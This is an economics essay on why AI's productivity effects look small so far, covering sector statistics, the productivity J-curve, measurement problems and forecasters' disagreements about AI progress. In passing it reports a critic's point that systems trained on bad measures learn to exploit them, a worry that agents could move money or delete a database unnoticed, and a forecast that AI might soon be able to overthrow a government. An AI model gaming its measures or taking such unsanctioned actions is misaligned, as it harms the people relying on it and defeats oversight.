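If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should be improving faster than others and faster than before. The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, looks like the best example. Its output per worker grew by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) describes this as a possible early effect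 of AI.

The sector's productivity had already grown by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so about 6 points of the increase are unusual. The sector also includes data centers, which need few employees once they are running. If a company opens another one and rents out its servers, the sector's output per worker rises even if nobody in publishing or telecommunications uses AI. Growth in demand for AI could therefore explain part of the increase without any worker getting more done.

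The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers. Judging by the numbers behind the St. Louis Fed's graph, though, its output per worker is about four times the average, so it produces roughly 7 percent of national output. Growing 6 percentage points faster than usual would then add about 0.4 points to national growth. This is a rough calculation, and a single good year may not last.

AI's contribution looks smaller in other comparisons. Li reports that surveys find the highest AI adoption in professional services, information, finance and education. When Li compared 2024 and 2025 with 2006 to 2019, only professional services had increased its contribution to national productivity growth more than other industries had. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explains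 little of the national pickup. A small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page lists retail and agriculture among the industries with the largest gains in total factor productivity in 2024.

Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth after 2019 with the share of its workforce at firms that use AI. Sectors with high adoption improved more on average, but there are so few sectors that the pattern could be due to chance. Retail weakened the pattern because its productivity accelerated sharply with little AI. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, but Syverson rightly warns against relying on that result, since removing the case that fits worst strengthens almost any weak pattern.

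*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts US industries into three groups by exposure to AI. The most exposed group had the highest productivity growth, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time. Firms in fast-growing industries may adopt AI because they have money and skilled staff, so productivity could be a cause of adoption as much as a result. The evidence that AI raises productivity would be stronger if the gap between the groups widened as AI spread.

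McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* finds no meaningful correlation in the United Kingdom between a sector's exposure to AI and the change in its productivity growth. Even in information and communication, the sector that looks best, productivity grew by 4.6 percent in a year, compared with 6.5 percent a year before the pandemic. Productivity growth sped up in water and waste, retail and temporary staffing, which have little exposure to AI. However, exposure is only a loose guide to actual use, as the survey by Bick and colleagues showed for American receptionists and construction equipment operators. The British data are also uncertain. Official statistics put the country's labor productivity growth at 1.1 percent over a year, while an experimental series based on payroll records put growth in output per hour at 3.0 percent.

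### The productivity J-curve

Firms may have to do a lot of work before a new technology pays off, and the statistics treat most of that work as if it produced nothing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson built a theory on this, the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity is at first too low and later too high, roughly tracing the letter J.

A hypothetical firm has ten workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. To make good use of AI, it takes one worker off production for a year to redesign how orders move through the office, while the other nine produce as much as before. The redesign is worth the $100,000 it cost. Afterwards, all ten work in production and each produces 5 percent more than before.

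| | Before | Year of redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Value of the redesign | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 |
| Output per worker including the redesign | $100,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by almost 17 percent, although the firm never becomes less productive and ends up only 5 percent more productive. If the tenth worker had built a new storeroom instead, statisticians would have counted the storeroom as investment and recorded no drop.

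The overshoot also affects total factor productivity. The new way of handling orders is an asset, like a machine. If a $100,000 machine costs $15,000 a year in wear and interest, it has to produce at least that much to be worth owning, so economists would credit $15,000 of output to capital, which is 1.5 percent of this firm's original output. Because the redesign isn't counted as capital, economists would record a 5 percent gain in total factor productivity when the correct figure is about 3.5 percent.

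Syverson reports that with earlier technologies, statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, and the cumulative error could reach double-digit percentages. Furman thinks some firms are in the dip now, with hours rising but not output, because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but don't yet know how. Furman says most firms barely use AI, and perhaps a tenth have learned to get large gains from it.

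The size of the national error could vary with how much work firms divert to adopting AI. If businesses now spend 1 percent of all hours on retraining and reorganizing for AI, up from nothing four years ago, recorded output per hour would be about 1 percent too low, and its growth about 0.25 points a year too slow. That growth error is several times Furman's estimate of AI's contribution so far. It would last only while the share of hours was rising. If the share then stayed at 1 percent, growth would look normal again, though the level would remain too low. The national accounts already count software that a firm writes for itself as investment, so the error is smaller than a list of all AI projects would suggest.

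The theory is sound as accounting, but it's easy to misuse. If the redesign in the example had failed, recorded output would have dropped by the same 10 percent and then returned to $1,000,000. During the dip, no one can tell whether the money was an investment or a waste. Syverson argues, correctly, that even persistently slow growth would not prove that AI has no effect, but then slow growth can't count as evidence for the theory either. US labor productivity hasn't dipped. Only the past year's adjusted total factor productivity looks like the bottom of a J, and those figures are the noisiest.

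### Electric motors and 1990s computers

Syverson's historical example of hidden investment is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Nineteenth-century factories ran on a single steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put a large one in place of the steam engine and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel, but the factories worked much as before.

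The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then place machines in the order the work was done instead of along a shaft, put up cheaper single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. To do this they had to design new factories, and few wanted to tear down an old one that still made money. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

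Computers followed a similar path over a shorter time. Much of the American productivity revival of the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to transform logistics and inventory management, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. A chain that knew each evening what every store had sold could match its orders to those sales, but only after it had changed its warehouses, deliveries and dealings with suppliers. If AI follows this pattern, its largest gains may come from firms outside the software industry that reorganize their work around it.

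The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares the present with that boom statistically. It models the economy as alternating between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and uses past patterns to estimate which kind of period we are in. With data through the end of 2025, it puts the probability of a high-growth period at 57 percent based on labor productivity, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity.

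The researchers then ran the model on data that ended in 1997, when the computer boom was under way but economists weren't yet sure of it. The signals were mixed then too, and labor productivity was again the more encouraging measure. They take this as grounds for "cautious optimism". The test shows that today's mixed signals are compatible with an early boom. It can't show how often a boom follows such signals, because it includes only the 1990s and no cases where mixed signals came to nothing. Li's adjusted total factor productivity also grew by 2 percent a year over the whole boom, from 1996 to 2004, almost three times as fast as since 2023.

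The timing of AI's productivity gains can't be predicted from history because there is no clear date to start counting from. A forty-year lag like electricity's, counted from ChatGPT's release, would put the surge in the 2060s. But Daly (2026), of the San Francisco Fed, places ChatGPT's arrival nearly 70 years after AI's beginnings, and by that count AI has already taken longer than electricity did.

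Some features of AI should make it spread faster. Daly points to an accessible, humanlike interface that drew in both the public and businesses. A firm can buy a subscription in minutes, office workers don't need a new building or computer to try a chatbot, and customers get improved models without changing their equipment. But changing who signs off on a loan or who answers for a wrong diagnosis may still take years, and in both historical cases productivity gains depended on changes in how people worked.

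Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but they note that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that level. They also note that integrating revolutionary technologies has usually taken a long time. A total gain of 10 percent would add almost 1 percentage point a year to growth if it arrived over ten years, and about 0.3 points if it took thirty.

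AI could also raise productivity less than computers did, Frey argues, because people have to check its output. A spreadsheet may contain wrong inputs, but it doesn't make up its arithmetic, and a search engine may return a useless document, but it doesn't make one up. A language model can produce plausible falsehoods, so anyone accountable for the result has to verify it, which takes much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey cites the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion with fabricated citations that the opposing lawyers discovered. Frey adds that firms that stop training junior staff may later have nobody who can do the checking.

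Checking absorbs part of the gain, as the reviews in GDPval showed. But Frey's main example of checking taking more time than AI saves is METR's finding that early-2025 tools slowed developers down, and better models have made that example much weaker. The time needed for checking also varies with the work. A program can check whether a cited court case exists with almost no effort, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the case supports the argument. Frey's argument gives a good reason to expect uneven gains, but it doesn't show that the total gain will be smaller than the gain from computers.

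According to Syverson, past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. Furman's forecast of an additional point would therefore put AI on a par with electricity or the computer. The additional 5 to 10 points a year that some enthusiasts predict would be unprecedented for a whole economy. Even a smaller pickup in growth, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year for ten years, would leave GDP per person about 7 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

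### What people get for free

GDP leaves out the help people get from free chatbots, and it can fall when that help replaces a paid service. If a tenant uses a free chatbot instead of a $150 adviser to write a letter that gets a deposit back, GDP is $150 lower than if the tenant had hired the adviser.

The uncounted benefit could be large. US GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year, so 1 percent of it is $300 billion. If 150 million Americans use free AI, it would have to be worth an average of $2,000 a year to each of them to reach that amount, which is about the value of saving two hours a week at $20 an hour. Some people surely gain that much, but others use it only occasionally, for things like recipes. The price of a subscription doesn't measure the value of free AI, because someone who refuses to pay $20 a month for a better model may still value the free one highly.

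Such benefits matter for judging how much AI improves people's lives, but they can't explain why businesses don't produce much more per hour. An insurer whose clerks handle twice as many claims will have higher productivity or lower hours whether or not the clerks also use a chatbot to plan their vacations. The statistics already left out free search engines, maps and encyclopedias in the 2010s, so only an increase in uncounted benefits could make recent growth look slower than it was.

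### Better products at changing prices

To find out how much more an industry produced, statisticians usually divide its revenue by a price index. If revenue rises by 5 percent and prices by 3 percent, output has grown by about 2 percent. The accuracy of this result depends on how well the index separates a higher price for the same product from a higher price for a better one.

Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. Suppose an accounting program goes from $20 to $26 a month and gains an assistant that sorts receipts. If customers value the assistant at $6, they get 30 percent more for 30 percent more money, so real output has grown. If statisticians treat the whole price increase as inflation, they miss that growth. They could also overstate growth by counting the assistant at full price when some customers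 don't want it.

The problem is worst in services, where a unit of output is hard to define. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the estimate. If an architect uses AI to offer each client five designs instead of two for the same fee, revenue stays the same, and so does recorded output unless the price index accounts for the wider choice. McKinsey argues that in many applications AI raises quality more than it saves time, and that official statistics capture quality imperfectly.

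Some of these errors cancel out in GDP. Suppose a law firm rents an AI model that has become twice as good at the same price. Statisticians may miss the improvement and understate the AI company's output. But they then also understate what the law firm used up, which overstates the law firm's own contribution by the same amount, so GDP is still right. GDP is too low only if the missed improvement reaches a final buyer, such as a household, a foreign customer or a firm making an investment. The errors distort comparisons between industries more, because AI's contribution can be counted in the wrong industry.

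### Spending on data centers

AI's clearest effect on GDP so far comes from building the equipment to run it. Furman describes AI as mainly a source of demand, with the data-center boom pushing up prices and employment. Soto and colleagues estimate that software, data centers, power facilities and computers made a meaningful contribution to GDP growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Software and computers contributed the most, but the total contribution varied greatly between quarters because the United States imports so much of the equipment.

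Imports and timing affect how much data center spending adds to GDP growth. In a hypothetical case, spending on data centers equals 2 percent of GDP and grows by half in a year, which adds 1 percentage point to GDP growth before imports are subtracted. If 60 percent of the additional money goes to foreign suppliers, only 0.4 points remain. If spending then stays at its new level for another year, it adds nothing to growth, because GDP growth depends on the change in spending, not its level.

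The data don't allow a precise figure. Soto and colleagues had to use broad categories that also include ordinary office computers and power lines for factories. Company reports have the same weakness. Amazon is consistently the largest spender among the big technology companies, but it also owns many warehouses. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

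Building data centers affects productivity less directly than it affects GDP. Construction adds to output, but builders also work more hours, so output per hour need not rise. If the orders keep suppliers busy, utilization and labor productivity rise, but only while the orders last. Once a data center is running, the country has more capital per worker.

The boom hasn't yet shown up clearly in the official measure of capital. BLS figures show that capital input grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, about as fast as in the previous four years. But the 2025 figure is preliminary and sorts capital into only 6 kinds of asset, compared with 90 for earlier years. Servers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so each dollar of servers has to contribute more per year than a dollar of office buildings. A calculation that groups servers with slower-aging equipment can miss part of that contribution.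 If the detailed data raise the growth of capital, they will lower total factor productivity by the amount that the new capital explains, and even more of 2025's growth will be attributed to better equipment rather than to better ways of using it.

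## Why informed people disagree about current AI

People who accept the same test results and economic figures can still expect very different things from AI. In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and economics, forecast that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

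### Two forecasters who changed their minds

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away.

Patel's reasons include METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and figures from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

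AI's progress in mathematics impressed Patel more. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, and it can measure whether a method works. Persistent trial and error would therefore be far more useful to the company than to a mathematics department.

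One critic, Cindy Wu, answered that the hard part is deciding what to measure, because a system trained on a bad measure learns to exploit it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposes measures that are hard to cheat, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one purpose often work for others. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works well for generating images.

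That is a good answer for the parts of AI research that already have such measures. Wu's objection still applies to the rest, since METR found models weak at designing evaluations, among other tasks. The most direct evidence against Patel is a test in which AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote up their results. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. But the test results appeared in July, so the agents ran on models older than the current ones, and Patel's forecast is about models that don't exist yet.

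Ajeya Cotra's change of mind is easier to examine because she made a numerical forecast. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20 percent chance each to less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress had looked faster.

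By March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and she now guessed that agents would be able to handle tasks of more than 100 hours by year-end. Part of her reasoning was that long tasks are often collections of shorter ones, just as a school test with 100 sums is 100 tasks of 30 seconds each rather than one 50-minute task. If most big software projects are like that, agents that can handle 80 hours of work could divide a project of any size among themselves. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole, and splitting six months of work into self-contained parts might take two months.

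In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours. That is close to Cotra's January forecast and about a quarter of her March guess, but METR had changed the tasks in between. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, nine months of progress from the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 in February would have led to about 68 hours. Working backwards from 27 hours at the same rate gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of just under 5 hours, slightly below the bottom of its confidence interval. Either the February estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high, or an hour of the new tasks is harder for AI than an hour of the old ones. So we can't say which of Cotra's forecasts was better, even though she had defined what she was predicting unusually well.

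Patel and Cotra were not alone in revising their views. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects forecasts that people reconsidered after reading METR's report on Anthropic. If ten people shorten their forecasts because of the same report, their revisions count as only one piece of evidence. Anthropic's redactions also kept the outsiders among these forecasters from checking most of METR's evidence.

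### Reasons to expect slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about exaggerated claims for AI, set out the best-known alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, rather than a separate species or an autonomous superintelligence. The title misleads people, so *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

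In the latest version of their view, written with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organizations can adapt than on how fast the models improve. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

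Most firms use AI lightly, as one would expect if this view is right. Its opponents can reply that AI might do some of the adapting itself. A new insurance company that gives most of its claims work to AI agents from the first day has no old procedures to change, and if it charges much less, its competitors have to follow or lose customers. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but so far very few firms work this way.

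The reply would be much stronger if AI research were automated. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in July, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. That exception covers what Patel predicts. Patel also says that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and that they can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. Small economic effects in 2026 are therefore compatible with both views. Narayanan and Patel do disagree about what automated research would lead to. Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work, whereas Patel expects automated research to lead quickly to systems that are better than people at everything.

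Erdil's doubts are about the automation of research. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he discusses whether AI could keep finding more efficient methods with a fixed stock of chips and data, with each improvement speeding up the next. He gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening on a large scale within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50 percent and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027.

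A calculation shows why current evidence can't settle whether AI progress will speed up or slow down. Suppose the efficiency of AI methods doubles in the next six months, and better AI then makes each later doubling take a fifth less time than the one before. The doublings would take 6, 4.8, 3.8 months and so on, and if nothing stopped the process, there would be no limit to how many could happen within 30 months. Now suppose instead that new ideas become harder to find, and each doubling takes a fifth longer than the one before. There would be fewer than four doublings in 30 months. But the first two would take about 11 months in the first case and 13 in the second, a difference far too small to detect with today's measurements.

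So forecasters have to rely on general judgments about how quickly ideas run out. Erdil thinks the evidence for runaway progress is too weak to give it high odds, while Kokotajlo thinks AI that has automated research will quickly overcome its present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do. Erdil puts the chance of runaway progress at about one in five, and Kokotajlo puts it at over one in two. According to Patel, they agreed that this is not a huge difference. They think governments need a plan at either probability.

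*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) criticizes economists, including Acemoglu, for basing forecasts on what AI fails at now, and Erdil's own forecast of 2040 shouldn't be read as that kind of extrapolation. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well mainly where a programmer could write down the rules in advance, but language models have since learned many tasks whose rules nobody can write down in advance.

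Erdil reasons instead from the human brain. Engineers can already match the brain's estimated computing power, so the missing piece is an equally good way of learning. Erdil estimates that evolution can have used at most 10⁴⁵ calculations to find one, and that people had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ on AI by the time of his estimate. If the number needed is equally likely to be any power of ten in between, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten. That gives up to a 20 percent chance of success by 2030. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, then says the result should be significantly higher because engineers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that all powers of ten are equally likely, but it does explain how someone can be impressed by AI's progress and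 still put full automation well over a decade away. Erdil has also changed his forecast since an earlier interview with Patel, when he thought the full automation of remote work would take about 30 years.

### A programmer's experience and a national average

In his widely read essay "Something Big Is Happening", Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI start-up, argued from his own experience with AI agents. Frey, an economist at Oxford, answered in May 2026 that the economy had "not played along", citing the San Francisco Fed's growth figure of 0.2 percent.

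Neither kind of evidence can refute the other. If one American worker in a thousand became three times as productive, national output would rise by 0.2 percent, which is less than the latest revision to a single quarter's figure. So Shumer could be entirely right about agents in his own work even if Frey could find no effect in the statistics. And the headline growth rate Frey quotes is for the last quarter of 2025, before the agents of 2026 came out. But one founder's experience is very weak evidence about the other 999 workers, and people often misjudge how much faster AI makes them.

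Frey's argument about checking is more useful than the 0.2 percent figure. He expects this "verification tax" to be low where mistakes do little harm and results are easy to test, and high where mistakes are serious and hard to see. He thinks agents make the problem worse because, unlike a chatbot that invents a paragraph, they can move money or delete a database before anyone notices. He proposes institutional remedies, such as audit trails and clear rules about who has to check what. A federal judge in Texas, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any text that AI drafted.

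By Frey's rule, people who build software should be among the first to gain a great deal, because a program can test much of their work. Frey disputes Shumer's step from software to everything else. Shumer's side could answer that AI will learn to do the checking too, which would leave less of it to people. So far AI judges have had mixed success. One passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human evaluators did.

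### What a solved problem measures

Mathematicians have the least reason to doubt what AI can do, but many object to the conclusions people draw from it. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's great open problems, according to Howlett's Scientific American article *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medalists accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark because they consider solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

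In the past the proxy worked well. Hardly anyone could solve a famous problem without a new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a company publishes a proof that no person has yet understood, most of that work remains. The medalists also fear that fewer people will be able to do it, since students develop their skills by working on problems. They see the same danger in other professions where years of training produce understanding along with the finished work.

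The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but some prominent mathematicians disagree with it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. But he thinks mathematicians have always ranged from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and he won't call either group wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the objections "will not age well". No single mathematician can fully absorb the thousands of pages in the classification of finite simple groups, and Nguyen thinks groups of mathematicians can interpret AI's proofs together, as they do with the classification.

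Nguyen's comparison shows that mathematicians can tolerate proofs that nobody fully understands, but that classification took people decades, whereas a model can produce hundreds of results at once. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests giving academic credit for explanations that show how someone could have arrived at an idea. Universities that did so would at least be rewarding what the medalists say they value.

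The declaration gives a reason not to judge how revolutionary AI is by counting solved problems as if each were worth what a human solution used to be worth. The same applies to other work that people valued partly for what they learned by doing it. For example, writing a first report trains a junior auditor as well as helping the client.

### Tools, tasks and standards

According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Cotra, experts' expectations of AI's impact differ by a factor of 1,000, and each side has an explanation for why the other is systematically wrong. Some of the differences have more ordinary causes.

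People use very different amounts of AI. One of OpenAI's heaviest users goes through $7,000 of AI a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is more in half an hour than the median yearly AI budget per employee at smaller US firms, which is $357. OpenAI doesn't pay the market price for its own agents, and spending more doesn't guarantee better results. But a researcher who keeps a team of agents running all day is judging a very different product from an office worker with a basic subscription.

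Better access wouldn't make everyone agree, though. A reader named Jim told Patel that he used AI in his job "day in and day out" and saw nothing like what Patel described. The kind of work people do probably matters more than their access. A mathematician can watch a model prove a theorem and have a program confirm it, while a manager who asks for a plan gets something plausible and may not know for a year whether it was good. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, thinks mathematicians can see the speed of AI's development more clearly than most other scientists. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) introduces a letter in which 42 mathematicians call for concern about this risk. Kapoor and colleagues, who concentrate on open-ended tasks, see a "growing chasm" between those and tasks with checkable results.

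This cause of disagreement has the best evidence of those proposed, because METR found the same difference when it tested models on both kinds of task. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended work. Mathematicians who judge AI by how well it proves theorems will be too optimistic about other fields, while video editors who generalize from their own work will be too pessimistic.

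Even people with the same tools and data can disagree. Epoch AI recorded a discussion between two of its researchers, Erdil and a colleague, whose forecasts for important milestones differed by factors of two or three. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who have both written about METR's measurements, discuss when AI could keep itself going without people. Cotra thinks this is close, and Lee thinks it may never happen. They talk mostly about robots and about tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and never write down. No current benchmark measures how much either will matter.

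Standards have shifted as well. On one podcast, Epoch AI's researchers asked the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve Millennium Prize problems. AI has now solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. People who then ask for something harder can seem impossible to satisfy. Sometimes that criticism is fair, but a test can also turn out to measure less than everyone thought. Many people would have assumed that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem could also edit videos. Patel finds that it can't, so it makes sense to test the two separately, without forgetting that the old test was hard.

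The speed of change makes it difficult to keep standards current. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found that keeping up with new information was one of the professionals' main difficulties, and that people fall back on familiar pictures of AI, from an ordinary software tool to a humanlike coworker. Someone who decided in 2023 that AI was an ordinary tool may not have reconsidered since. The interviews are too old to show how professionals see today's agents, but keeping up has surely not become easier.

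### Who gains from which view

People most often attribute opinions they dislike to financial interest. Shumer runs an AI company, and Nguyen works for one. Cotra reports that Anthropic, which recently sold shares to the public, wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The statement could attract investors, but companies can be sued for misleading investors, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

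The other side has interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book and have just founded a research organization based on the same view. Mathematicians have spent their lives learning to prove theorems and would like that skill to remain valuable. Gowers discloses that he gets early access to some of OpenAI's models but has never taken money from the company. He adds that AI's success has removed one of the main reasons for his own research on automatic theorem proving.

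Yet people's interests predict their views poorly in these cases. Erdil works at Google DeepMind and expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, who works for a small research group. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that within a year AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure them, a position that would not promote their products. The Royal Society mathematicians are also alarmed by the speed of progress, though they state in their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies.

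These cases involve only a handful of prominent people, so they don't show that money has no influence in general. They do suggest that a claim deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, so the most convincing sentence in the medalists' declaration may be the one that concedes what AI can do.

### Too fast, with little change at work

The public seems to think AI is developing too fast, even though most workers report little change in their own work. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults held that view, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. According to the St. Louis Fed, about 39 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week. In the Census Bureau's survey, more than half of such users said they would have needed at most two extra hours without AI.

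Together, these two surveys imply that at most about 17 percent of workers saved more than two hours a week. Even if all of them thought AI was developing too fast, most of the 64 percent would still be people whom AI saves little or no time at work. This calculation is rough because it combines different surveys and the poll also included adults without jobs.

These answers are compatible because the questions are about different things. One is about how fast the technology is developing, and people can answer it with their children's schooling, faked videos or next year's models in mind. The other is about how much time AI saved them last week. A villager can think the government is building a motorway too fast without ever having driven on it. Someone who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions adapt slowly has a particular reason to worry about speed, because a fast-developing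 technology can cause more trouble for courts and schools that are slow to change.

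## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

All four explanations for the gap between AI's abilities and its measured economic effects predict small effects for now, so another year of small effects would not favor any of them. They make different predictions about what clients, teams, firms and prices will do as the models improve:

| Explanation | What it predicts for the next one to three years | What would count strongly against it |
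|---|---|---|
| Tests overstate usefulness | Scores keep rising, but clients still reject most complete projects that AI delivers, or pay heavily for repairs | Clients accept most such projects at their usual standard, including kinds of work that no benchmark covers |
| Other steps limit output | Single tasks get much faster, but teams finish hardly any more work, and queues grow at reviews and approvals | Randomly chosen teams with AI finish far more work, although the slow steps stay as they are |
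| Use is shallow and adjustment slow | Firms that use AI heavily pull ahead of similar firms, and national gains grow as others follow | Firms with two or three years of heavy use and reorganized work do no better than similar light users |
| Statistics miss or misattribute the gains | Customers get cheaper or better services, while recorded output hardly changes | The price and quality of a fixed job develop as they do in services that barely use AI |

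An observation in the last column would show that an explanation isn't the main one, though it could still contribute. Bottlenecks and slow adjustment are hard to separate at first. A weekly approval meeting at an insurer looks like a bottleneck, but if the insurer abolishes the meeting two years later and output jumps, the problem was slow adjustment. The two explanations therefore differ mainly in what they predict for firms that have had time to reorganize.

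The slow-adjustment explanation also needs a deadline, because without one no result could refute it. In Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group, measured productivity can lag for more than a decade. Evidence from individual firms should come sooner. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026) cites a study of US manufacturers by McElheran and colleagues, who found that AI lowered labor productivity at first, but that growth and better performance followed. The latest published responses about AI in the Census survey they used cover 2020 to 2022, so the pattern may not hold for language models.

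### How long national figures take to show a change

Suppose AI permanently raises yearly productivity growth by δ percentage points. Growth also varies from year to year for other reasons, with a standard deviation of σ points. The average over n years then has a standard error of σ/√n, which is the typical size of its chance error. By a common rule of thumb, the rise stands out once it is at least twice as large as that:

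δ ≥ 2σ / √n, so n ≥ (2σ / δ)²

If σ were 1.2 points, a rise of 0.5 points would take (2.4 / 0.5)² years, or about 23, to stand out. A rise of 1.5 points would take less than three years.

The standard deviation is somewhat larger in historical data. Yearly growth rates calculated from FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics index in the St. Louis Fed's database, have a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points from 1988 to 2024, or 1.24 without the pandemic years. An older official table, *Changes in productivity and related data, business and nonfarm business sectors, 1948-2000*, gives 1.62 for the nonfarm business sector.

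| Years used | Standard deviation | Wait for a rise of 0.5 points | Wait for a rise of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2024 | 1.45 | 34 years | about 4 years |
| 1988–2024 without 2020–2022 | 1.24 | 25 years | under 3 years |
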